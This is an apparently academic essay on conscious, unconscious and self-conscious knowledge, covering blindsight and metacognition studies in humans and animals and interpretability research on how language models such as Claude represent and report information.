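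In a 2018 letter, Olivia Carter, Block and others objected that neither global availability nor self-monitoring is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this assumes what is in dispute. They pointed out that aspects of both abilities are disturbed in blindsight and psychosis. However, if both fail together in these patients, their cases can't show which ability subjective experience depends on.

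### The same accuracy with different awareness

To study awareness separately from task performance, researchers need conditions in which people report different amounts of awareness but do the task equally well. *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness* explains that otherwise a difference in brain activity might reflect how well people could do the task.

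Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, used metacontrast masking, in which a second shape appears around the position of the first and makes it hard to see. They found two delays between the shapes at which people identified the first shape equally accurately, but reported consciously seeing it more often at one delay than at the other. The delay with more reported awareness produced more activity in area 46, part of the prefrontal cortex. Rosenthal counts this as support for his higher-order theory of consciousness, since he expects higher-order awareness to occur in the prefrontal cortex.

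A person could produce this pattern without any higher-order thoughts. Suppose that at one delay, an X produces evidence that averages 1 and an O produces evidence that averages −1, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At another delay, the averages are 2 and −2 and the standard deviation is 3. She will identify about 75% of the letters correctly at either delay, because the signal and the noise have both doubled. But if she says "I saw it" whenever the evidence is more than 2 away from zero, she will say so on about 28% of trials at the first delay and 59% at the second.

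The matching may also have failed. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and the effect disappeared once they measured accuracy with a forced-choice task that removes response bias. Researchers have also found it hard to identify healthy people who do better than chance with no awareness at all. *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment by Megan Peters and Lau in which people judged the direction of a faint striped patch and bet on their answers. The thresholds for being right and for betting successfully were similar. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports a negative result for faces. The case for separating awareness from performance in healthy people is therefore weaker than the 2006 experiment suggested.

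### Good perception with poor confidence

Damage to the front of the brain provides better evidence that perception and self-monitoring can separate. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex to 11 patients with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 people without brain damage.

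In one task, people saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the circle with more dots. A computer adjusted the difference between the circles to keep accuracy similar across people. In the other task, people studied lists of 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied from each pair. In both tasks, they rated their confidence after every choice. The researchers divided each person's meta-d′ by their d′, which gives a ratio of 1 for an ideal observer.

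| Group | Dot choices correct | Ratio for dots | Ratio for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 65.9% | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 65.6% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| No brain damage | 64.6% | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients judged the dots as well as anyone else and were about as confident on average, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right. It was about as informative as that of an ideal observer who got only 57% of the choices right. Their confidence about words was normal, so they hadn't misunderstood the scale or lost a general ability to judge themselves.

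The responsible area can't be identified precisely from seven patients whose damage often extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. The difference from the temporal lobe group was also of borderline statistical significance. However, the result fits other evidence. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, concluded from earlier work that the accuracy of people's self-judgements can vary separately from their performance. They also suggested that judging an answer already given relies on different prefrontal regions from predicting how well one will do.

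The patients had conscious knowledge about the dots and could report it. They also had self-conscious beliefs, since they could say how sure they were, but these beliefs were less accurate than usual. The study therefore doesn't show conscious knowledge without any self-conscious knowledge. It also doesn't show that the patients saw the dots as vividly as other people did, because Fleming and colleagues didn't ask about visibility. They mention an earlier experiment in which patients with prefrontal damage reported seeing masked targets less clearly.

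### Fingers that slow after an error

Typists provide evidence in the other direction. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had skilled typists type words on a computer that corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and blame themselves for the inserted errors. But their fingers slowed after real errors, even when the screen showed the right word, and did not slow after inserted ones.

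Some process in the typists evidently detected which keys they had pressed wrongly, and this affected their typing but not their reports. Dehaene and colleagues treat this as C2 without C1. They also cite evidence that a brain response that normally follows errors can occur when people haven't noticed the error. Alternatively, the typists may have briefly felt the wrong keystroke and then trusted the screen when asked. Asking them after every keystroke might settle this, but it would also disrupt the typing.

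If the typists were unaware of their errors, the slowing shows unconscious monitoring, which is not self-conscious knowledge. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* argues, against Rosenthal, that experiments on metacognition show people being aware of a mental state that does not become conscious. Rosenthal can reply that detecting an error, or assessing a state, is not the sort of awareness he means. He would then need an independent way to tell when that awareness is present.

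### A ladder or a grid

Unconscious, conscious and self-conscious knowledge are better classified along two dimensions than ranked on a single scale. One dimension is whether the actor can observe the knowledge and use it as a reason. The other is whether the knowledge is about the actor's own conscious contents.

| What the knowledge is about | The actor can't observe it | The actor can observe it |
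|---|---|---|
| Anything else, such as the battery | Unconscious knowledge, as in the charger circuit | Conscious knowledge, such as "the battery is low" |
| The actor's own conscious contents | Unconscious knowledge, such as Rosenthal's usual higher-order thought | Self-conscious knowledge, such as "I would not notice a low battery" |

A ladder leaves no room for the lower left cell. Self-conscious knowledge requires some conscious knowledge by definition, but self-monitoring may sometimes happen unconsciously.

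The dimensions can be separate and still be statistically related, so "orthogonal" may suggest too much. Dehaene and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which invisible moving dots helped people judge the direction of visible ones but didn't improve their confidence judgements. They also report that infants' and adults' brains responded to errors only when the stimuli were visible. In these experiments, people monitored themselves well only when they could consciously see what they were judging. An actor's place in the grid can also vary from one topic to another, so it is safer to classify particular pieces of knowledge than whole actors. Someone with prefrontal damage may know very well which words she remembers but have little idea whether she counted the dots correctly.

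## Which kinds of knowledge animals have been shown to have

Someone with prefrontal damage can say how sure she is that she counted some dots correctly, but an animal can't, so experimenters have to find a behaviour that one kind of knowledge would produce and another would not. Outcome devaluation is one such test, but it doesn't show that rats can use what they know about the food for anything except deciding whether to press the lever.

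Weiskrantz used "commentary keys" to separate what a person can do from what he is aware of. The patient G.Y. had two keys for guessing which way a spot had moved in his blind field, and two more for indicating whether he had any experience of it, however slight. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) reports that when the contrast was lowered, G.Y. soon stopped reporting any experience but still guessed the direction well. An animal can take a similar test if it can learn one response to a stimulus and another that classifies the stimulus.

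However, the animal learns the classifying response for a reward, so the response may not mean what a person means by "I saw it". Hampton, in *Animal consciousness*, contrasts "inclusivists", who infer consciousness when an animal behaves as conscious people do, with "agnostics", who first want a theory of what consciousness contributes to behaviour. An agnostic might ask why a cockroach would need to feel conscious fear in order to run away from a shoe. This dispute is mostly about experience, but experiments on behaviour can show whether an animal can use a piece of information for several purposes, even if nobody can find out what the animal feels.

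### Lights that monkeys touch but classify as absent

Research on blindsight began with monkeys. In the 1960s, Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a rhesus monkey named Helen, who then seemed completely blind. Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that he sat with her and offered her treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and within a week she could touch a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. She could use visual information, but nobody had given her a way to indicate whether she saw anything.

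In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with damage on one side of the brain, which impaired only half of their visual field. In one task, a light flashed briefly in a corner of a touch screen, and the monkey earned a reward for touching that spot. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even for lights in the impaired half. In another task, some trials had no light, and on those trials the monkey had to touch a large white square. When a light appeared in the impaired half, the monkeys touched the square, as if there had been no light.

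*Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (Cowey and Stoerig, 1997) reports the same result in three monkeys, with lights bright enough for them to locate almost perfectly. The monkeys also learned to respond differently to one light and to two. When one of a pair fell in the impaired half of the visual field, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if they had seen only the other light.

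The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly objected that the two main tasks made different demands. In the first, a monkey only has to remember to touch whatever flashes. In the second, it also has to remember what to do when nothing flashes, which might narrow its attention so much that it misses lights in the impaired half. If so, it could have seen the same lights consciously in the easier task.

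Allen-Hermanson (2010), in *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found*, accepts that the original experiments don't rule out a disorder of attention, but finds that explanation unlikely. People with one well-known disorder of visual attention can recognise a single object but can't point to it. The monkeys had the opposite problem. They could touch a light but couldn't recognise fruit or a model snake in the impaired half of their visual field, although a snake ought to attract a monkey's attention. Researchers have also found that monkeys with this kind of damage look at a target in the impaired half sooner if an arrow has shown them which side to expect it on, so they can direct some attention there.

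Allen-Hermanson was also puzzled that the monkeys didn't touch the light in the second task, since they would still have earned a reward. He suggests that the conscious judgement that nothing is there suppresses the unconscious response. A simpler explanation may be that every trial in the first task had a light, so a monkey that noticed nothing lost nothing by guessing, whereas in the second task it would usually do better by touching the square.

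To answer Mole and Kelly, he proposed a test in which the monkey would classify and identify a stimulus with one touch. It would touch a green square if a letter had appeared and a red square if none had, and each square would have separate regions for X and O. Suppose an X flashed in the impaired half and the monkey touched the X region of the red square. It would have identified the letter correctly while classifying it as absent, which a distracted monkey could do only by luck.

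### The same light in both tasks

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, dealt with the problem more directly by using identical targets in both tasks and running them in the same session. They removed the left primary visual cortex of two Japanese macaques. At first, the monkeys could barely locate targets in the affected half of the visual field, but after about eight weeks their accuracy had stabilized at over 90%.

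In the forced-choice task, a target appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, only 30% of trials had a target, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still on the others. If a monkey notices a fraction n of the targets and guesses on the rest, its accuracy in the forced-choice task should be

n + (1 − n)/2.

A monkey that is right 93.8% of the time would therefore notice 87.6% of the targets. If it noticed as many in the yes-no task, it should look at the correct place on about 87.6% of the trials that had a target. Yoshida and Isa also tested low-contrast targets in the unaffected half to check whether any faint stimulus would produce a shortfall.

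| Target | Monkey | Correct in forced choice | Expected in yes-no task | Found in yes-no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected half | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Affected half | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Faint, unaffected half | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, unaffected half | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The monkeys missed far more targets than expected in the affected half, but not when the targets were merely faint. To calculate sensitivity separately from caution, the experimenters also varied how often a target appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to look. In the affected half, sensitivity was still lower in the yes-no task, although it was better than chance. The monkeys weren't unusually cautious there either and were, if anything, too willing to look.

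These results make it harder to explain monkey blindsight as poor vision combined with reluctance to respond. Phillips answered the similar finding with G.Y. by suggesting that G.Y.'s standard for saying "yes" may have been unstable. The same could be true of the monkeys, but only if their standard was much less stable for targets in the affected half of the visual field than for faint targets in the other half.

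Faint stimuli may sometimes produce a similar gap in animals without brain damage, although Yoshida and Isa's faint targets didn't. Hampton and his colleagues trained five healthy monkeys to touch whichever of four locations had briefly contained an object, and separately to indicate whether an object had appeared. The monkeys could locate objects they failed to detect.

A monkey in the classifying task can also give only two answers, "light" or "blank". *Are hemianopic monkeys and a human hemianope aware of visual events* (Cowey and Alexander, 2012) describes experiments in which monkeys again classified lights in the blind half as blanks, but took longer to do so than on real blank trials, so the light evidently affected them. They may have noticed that something had happened without seeing a light, as G.Y. sometimes does with fast movement, and chosen "blank" because it was the closer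 answer. If so, they had a little conscious knowledge that the experiment gave them no way to express.

Even with this qualification, the experiments are good evidence that a monkey can hold visual information it can use for some purposes but not others. In the unaffected half of its visual field, the same monkey can use a light both to decide where to reach and to classify the trial. We would expect this kind of difference between unconscious and conscious knowledge, although the experimenters trained both uses.

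### Cues with opposite effects

Researchers can compare how healthy monkeys respond to brief and longer stimuli without needing the monkeys to classify them. Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, first tested 36 people. A star marked one of two treasure chests on a screen, and the reward was always in the other chest. When people could see the star clearly, they quickly learned to choose the unmarked chest. When the star appeared for only 17 or 33 milliseconds before another image masked it, they reported no awareness of it and chose the correct chest less than half the time.

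Rhesus monkeys did the same. They learned to use the clearly visible star, but after hundreds of trials with the brief one they were right only 43.5% of the time. The effect is small but reliable. If a monkey followed the brief star on a fraction f of trials and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be (1 − f)/2, so f would be 0.13, or about one trial in eight.

In a second task, the monkeys had to move their eyes to a target that always appeared opposite the cue. They learned to look away from a cue that lasted at least a quarter of a second, and so found the target faster. A very brief cue slowed them down, apparently by drawing their attention to the wrong side.

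The change of direction matters more than the size of the effect, because if a brief star were just a weaker version of a longer one, we might expect monkeys to avoid it less often, but not to choose it. Ben-Haim and colleagues conclude that monkeys, much like people, have a conscious and an unconscious mode of visual processing.

But two unconscious processes could also produce the reversal. One might automatically turn an animal toward any flash, while the other lets it learn to turn away but needs a stronger signal to do so. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, argues that the results are equally consistent with learning without awareness. He also considers it circular to validate the test on people's reports and then treat similar behaviour in monkeys as evidence of awareness.

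In a related objection, Hampton asks why people should need consciousness to look away from a star when they can unconsciously learn grammars and complicated movements. He also denies that the experiment shows a double dissociation. That would require two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes, but Ben-Haim and colleagues varied only how long the cue lasted and used only one type of task.

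By the standard of observability, the brief star is a good example of a bid. It made one choice slightly more likely, and the monkeys never learned to use it in any other way. The longer star less clearly provided a reason, because practice could have produced a strict link from a star on the left to a movement to the right. An experimenter could test this by giving a trained monkey a new use for the star's location. For example, a monkey that already knew how to point to things it had seen might be able to point to where the star had been without further training.

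Researchers can also study what monkeys see without training them to report it. *A new no-report paradigm* describes a method that uses binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and a person sees them alternately.

 

Each picture contained a spot that jumped around, and people's eyes followed the spot in whichever picture they were seeing. In the six people tested for *A new no-report paradigm*, eye movements agreed with button presses about 93% of the time. The researchers then used the method with two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw. This removes the worry that a monkey's report is just a trained response. But the 93% comes from people, so the method assumes that monkeys' eyes also follow the spot in the picture they are seeing.

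### Neurons that predict a crow's answer

In 2020, Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert looked for a similar distinction in the brains of crows. On some trials they showed a crow a mark so faint that the crow sometimes missed it, and on others they showed nothing. After a delay, a coloured signal told the crow how to answer. One colour meant it should respond if there had been a mark, and another if there had not. The crow couldn't prepare its movement during the delay because it didn't yet know which answer required one.

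Nieder and his colleagues recorded from neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the crow's forebrain. Soon after the mark appeared, the neurons' activity mostly reflected how strong the mark was. Later activity predicted the crow's answer, even when the answer was wrong. They called this a neural correlate of sensory consciousness. Monkeys have comparable neurons. According to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, some cells in their prefrontal cortex respond most strongly about 210 milliseconds after a stimulus that the monkey detects.

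Gutfreund objects that the neurons may reflect a perceptual decision, which an animal could make without experiencing anything. Every animal has to make choices from uncertain evidence, and something in its brain must differ depending on what it chooses. If that were enough for consciousness, all behaving animals would be conscious. Nieder and his colleagues concede that they don't know whether crows have phenomenal consciousness, but suggest that the birds may have access consciousness. Gutfreund replies that if access consciousness doesn't require experience, any system that adapts its behaviour would have it.

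A stricter definition of access would exclude many such systems, including the charger circuit. When a mark has appeared, however, the crow uses that information to move or to hold still, depending on the colour it is shown. This makes conscious knowledge more plausible in crows, but it isn't conclusive, because they had practised every combination of mark and colour and could have learned each one as a separate rule.

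### Declining to answer

To test for self-conscious knowledge, experimenters need to find out whether an animal knows something about its own knowledge. In 1995, David Smith and his colleagues reported an experiment with a dolphin that had learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it decline to classify a tone. The dolphin used this paddle mainly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to classify. People given the same task behaved similarly.

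Smith and his colleagues also trained monkeys to classify screens as dense or sparse, with a time-out for wrong answers and a third response that skipped the trial. The monkeys mostly skipped screens near the boundary. Comstock calls the inference from such results an argument from analogy: people who skip these trials usually do so because they know they are uncertain, so animals that skip the same trials may also know they are uncertain.

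In 2001, Hampton tested memory instead of perception. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a test in which it had to pick out that picture from several. It received a peanut if it picked the right picture, nothing if it picked a wrong one, and a guaranteed but less attractive food pellet if it declined the test. On some trials it had to take the test.

Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't avoid. They also declined the test more often after long delays. On a few trials Hampton showed them no picture to remember, and they usually declined the test.

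Researchers have found similar behaviour in animals much less closely related to people. Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported in 2007 that rats which had to classify a noise as short or long could decline the test before the two levers appeared. They declined more often when the noise was of medium length, and were less accurate on difficult noises when they had to answer than when they chose to. In a study published in 2013, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron trained honeybees to choose between targets, rewarding correct choices with sugar solution and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. The bees left without choosing more often when a trial was difficult, and did better as a result. They also opted out of difficult trials in a new task.

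### How an animal could learn when to decline

An animal could learn to skip difficult trials without knowing anything about its own knowledge. Suppose that, to a monkey, food is worth 1 and a time-out costs 1, and that declining has come to have a small fixed value of 0.2. The monkey has learned from experience how well each response pays for each type of screen. These are invented numbers:

| Screen | Chance of being right | Average value of answering | Value of declining |
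|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dense | 95% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fairly dense | 75% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Borderline | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |

If the monkey simply makes the response with the highest value, it will answer the first two types of screen and decline the third. If all three are equally common, it will get 85% of the tests it takes right when it can decline, and about 73% when it can't. It will therefore do better on the tests it chooses to take, although it stores only values for types of screen and no information about itself.

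This explanation fits the rats well. They could decline before the levers appeared, but they had already heard the noise, so they could have learned to decline after noises of medium length. It might also explain the bees' behaviour in their original task, but not, without some addition, why they opted out in a new one.

Hesitation could provide that addition. An animal that sees a borderline screen may look back and forth between the two answers before responding. It can notice this movement, or just the delay, and learn that it does better by declining when it has hesitated. The same cue would be available in any difficult task. On this account, as Comstock puts it, the animal is reading the state of its body, not its mind.

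Carruthers, who argues that people have to interpret their own attitudes, gives an explanation that relies on beliefs and desires rather than learned responses. It runs as follows for a monkey with two keys, one for dense screens and one for sparse ones:

1. A clearly dense screen gives the monkey a strong belief that the screen is dense. It wants food, so it presses the "dense" key.
2. A borderline screen gives it a weak belief that the screen is dense and an equally weak belief that it is sparse.
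3. It wants food and also wants to avoid a time-out, so it has weak desires both to press the "dense" key and not to press it.
4. A mechanism that Carruthers calls a gatekeeper detects that the competing plans are too close in strength. It stops the monkey from acting on either and makes it look for more information or choose some other response.

All these beliefs are about screens, keys and food. The monkey has a weak belief, but it doesn't believe that its belief is weak. Justin Couchman and colleagues replied that the gatekeeper is itself a form of metacognition, because it assesses the results of other mental processes and changes the animal's strategy. Comstock disagrees, comparing the gatekeeper to the metal strip in a thermostat, which responds to temperature without being conscious of it.

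Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "metacognition". Even if the gatekeeper counts as metacognition, Carruthers's account does not require the monkey to have self-conscious knowledge of what the gatekeeper detects.

### What better experiments rule out

Some of these explanations don't apply when an animal has to choose before the test appears. Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take the memory test before they saw the possible answers, so they couldn't have been responding to how hard the choice between them looked or to their own hesitation over it. They also couldn't have been judging the correct picture's appearance, because it was no longer on the screen.

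Cues inside the monkey are harder to rule out. If a strong memory had usually led to a peanut and a weak one to nothing, the monkey might have learned to decline whenever its memory was weak. This would be a response to the state of its memory, and so a simple kind of metacognition. But the weak memory could act as a bid for declining, just as low voltage acts as a bid for turning toward the charger. Inattention on some trials could also have made the monkey both remember badly and decline more often.

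Delayed feedback makes it harder to learn which stimuli to avoid. In the experiments that Comstock describes, monkeys found out how well they had done only after a block of trials, such as four, so they couldn't tell which answers had been right. They still declined the difficult trials. Comstock concludes that learned associations can explain the early experiments but not these.

Mike Le Pelley argued in 2012 that they can, showing that a simple model of learning from reward could reproduce the monkeys' behaviour even with delayed feedback. To see how this could work, suppose a monkey gets 95% of easy screens and 50% of borderline ones right, and averages 80% on the other three trials in a block. If it credits each answer with the result of the whole block, an easy screen will seem to lead to 83.75% success and a borderline one to 72.5%. The difference is only a quarter as large as with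 immediate feedback, but the monkey can still learn from it given enough trials.

Another control is to give the animal a second task. Smith and his colleagues found that making monkeys hold information in memory during the test reduced their use of the uncertainty response more than their ability to classify the screens. This suggests that declining depends on some limited resource that a well-practised habit wouldn't need, which is evidence against the view that the monkeys decline borderline screens out of fixed habit. However, Carruthers could reply that comparing two weak beliefs uses the same resource.

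Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace trained two monkeys to bet on their own answers in perceptual tasks by touching a symbol for a large or small bet after each answer. When the researchers gave them a memory task, the monkeys soon made larger bets after correct answers than after wrong ones. This transfer to a new task rules out explanations that depend on particular stimuli, such as a learned association between a certain picture and a certain bet. The monkeys could still have relied on how quickly they had answered, since quick answers are more often right in many tasks.

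Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos tested free-ranging rhesus monkeys without training them. In their 2016 study, the monkeys searched for food in a forked tube. Monkeys that hadn't seen which arm the food was in were more likely to go first to a place where they could look into both arms. They couldn't have learned to do this in the experiment, because nobody had rewarded them for it before. But an animal that lacks a belief about where food is might also look around for it, without representing that it doesn't know.

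Together, these experiments make it likely that monkeys respond to the state of their own knowledge, at least in some tasks. No single cue explains all the results, although different cues could explain different ones. The evidence from rats and bees is weaker, because they could more easily have learned to use cues from the stimuli or from their own behaviour.

Self-conscious knowledge also requires that the animal can combine the fact that it doesn't remember with other facts. An experimenter might train a monkey to decline memory tests and, in unrelated sessions, teach it that one lever shows a picture again and another brings a companion who knows the answer. The experimenter could then test the monkey's memory without letting it decline. Suppose that when it had forgotten the picture, it pulled the first lever if that lever was working and the second if it wasn't, and that it pulled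 neither when it remembered. A learned link from weak memory to declining would not explain this, because the monkey couldn't decline. Even then, an agnostic could doubt that the monkey felt uncertain.

### Recognising oneself in a mirror

The mirror test is a much better-known test of self-awareness, but it concerns a different kind of knowledge. In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup marked anaesthetised chimpanzees in places they could see only with a mirror. When the chimpanzees woke up and looked in one, they touched the marks on their own faces. Some researchers take this as evidence that chimpanzees are aware of themselves.

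Masanori Kohda and his colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, pass a version of the mirror test. The researchers put a brown mark on the fish's throats. After seeing it in a mirror, the fish scraped their throats against the bottom of the tank. They didn't when the mark was transparent or when they had no mirror. Critics suggested that the mark might have irritated the skin, but that wouldn't explain why the fish needed to see it.

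In 2023, Kohda and his colleagues reported that cleaner fish with experience of mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When the researchers combined one fish's face with another's body, the fish's response depended on the face. A photograph doesn't move with the fish, so the fish couldn't have recognised itself by comparing movements. The researchers concluded that a cleaner fish has a mental image of its own face, much as people do.

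If this interpretation is right, the fish sees a face that matches its image of itself, with a brown spot below it that looks like a parasite. It concludes that the parasite is on its own throat and scrapes it off. This would be an impressive use of information, and perhaps of conscious knowledge, because the fish combines what it sees in the mirror with what it knows about its own face. But the conclusion is about its throat, so the fish could reach it without knowing about its own mental states, such as what it sees, remembers or intends.

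Rhesus monkeys show why one test should not be used in place of the other. They usually fail the mark test, although they are among the animals with the best evidence of monitoring their own memories. They may also recognise themselves more often than the mark test suggests. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) reports that monkeys with head implants for recording brain activity consistently directed behaviour at their own bodies in front of a mirror, and soon stopped treating the reflection as another monkey. Monkeys may be interested enough to investigate a large implant but not a small mark. If so, passing the mark test depends partly on a monkey's interest in the mark, which has very little to do with whether it knows that it has forgotten a picture.

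## Which kinds of knowledge language models have been shown to have

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Unlike a monkey, it can be asked what it remembers, but its answer may be poor evidence. The model has learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe their own minds, so it could describe itself convincingly in the same way even if the description were entirely false. Researchers do have a great advantage over those who study animals, because they can record every number a model computes, change some of them, and see how its answers change.

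### Where a model holds information

A language model holds information in its weights, its activations and the text it is processing. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for each token in a series of layers, each building on the one before. The text includes whatever the model has already written.

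A language model can observe the text more easily than its activations or weights. It can quote an earlier sentence, notice a mistake in it or draw a conclusion from it. It can't read its weights at all. When someone asks for the capital of France, the weights produce activations that lead to "Paris", much as a person remembers the answer without inspecting the connections between her brain cells. This knowledge is still conscious by the test of observability, because the model can bring it up and use it for many purposes.

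Activations are the difficult case because some may help determine the next word without being available to the model for anything else. An engineer can print all of them but, as with attaching a debugger to the battery robot, this doesn't show that the model itself can use them.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed "36 + 59 =". They found two parallel processes whose results came together near the end:

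1. One process estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and got roughly 92.
2. The other process used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. Later layers combined the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found no step inside the model that corresponded to carrying the 1.

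This is good evidence of unconscious knowledge, since the model used a procedure that it then described wrongly. But the procedure isn't a fixed link from one prompt to one answer, because the process for last digits was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation from the volume number, with no plus sign in the text.

The evidence is limited because the tracing method replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation, which could miss a step. The model may also have taken the question as a request to explain how to add such numbers. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the case to choice blindness in people but caution that researchers haven't yet documented the parallel well enough.

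### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a model can observe. They started from activations that make a model ready to say a word, whether or not it then says the word. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Jacobian lens calculates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the model's score for every token, both at that point in the text and later, and averages the effect over 1,000 texts. For example, suppose that one pattern of activation raises the score for "spider" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three texts, and that another changes it by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. The first pattern has an average effect of 0.3, so it generally makes the model more likely to say "spider". The second has an average effect of 0, so the increase it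 caused in the first text was particular to that text.

Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

J = average of (change in the last layer's activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activations the researchers want to read, and W is the fixed table of numbers the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the patterns the lens picks out. About 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

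In one test, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

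Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing any of the model's information about spiders would have had the same effect. They used a different method to find the model's representation of the unspoken step, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part made up only 10 to 15% of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part worked in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the J-space from changing in response. Most of what the model represented about the unspoken step therefore made little difference to its reasoning unless it reached the J-space.

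The lens also picked up the result of each step in a longer calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the readout in successive layers. This is compatible with the findings about 36 + 59, which came from a different model, because a model may be able to observe the result of each step without being able to observe how it got the result. Similarly, a person who doubles 21 in her head has 42 in mind without being able to say how she got it.

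### The same information with and without access

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model several tasks that needed the same information, and changed that information in the J-space. In one experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage. In another, they replaced line lengths in the forties with ones in the sixties.

| Information changed | Task | Normal result | Result after the change |
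|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Language | Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Language | Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Language | Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |
| Line length | Say how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 |
| Line length | Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
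| Line length | Continue the passage with suitable line breaks | Normal breaks | Normal breaks |

The pattern in these examples held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. When the J-space contained the wrong information, the model could still write Spanish and break its lines correctly, but it couldn't correctly report the language or reason from it.

Before any change, the lens showed the word "Spanish" in the J-space in all four language tasks, even when the model didn't need it there. It showed the line length only when the model had to report it or work something out from it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the information the model uses to place line breaks to blindsight, because it affects behaviour but isn't in the form the model reports from.

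The comparison with blindsight is only partly right, because the model could report the line length when a task required it, while a blindsight patient can't do this with a letter in his blind field. If the model retrieves the same count it uses to break lines, the line length is conscious knowledge that isn't always in mind. If it instead counts the characters again for the task, the first count could still be unconscious.

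The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at every token. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. It did much worse at writing sonnets and at questions that required an unspoken step. Its performance on mathematical problems dropped much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

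Gurnee and colleagues accept that they can't predict in advance whether a given task will use the J-space. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't need it. Yet suppressing the J-space reduced scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Multiple-choice questions may be easier under suppression because the model only has to recognise the fact.

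### A workspace or a collection of useful patterns

Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space meets their criterion for global availability, one of their two requirements for a conscious machine. They also expect a workspace to hold very little at once and to admit each piece of information either fully or not at all. The 25 active patterns seem too many for such a workspace, but several may belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

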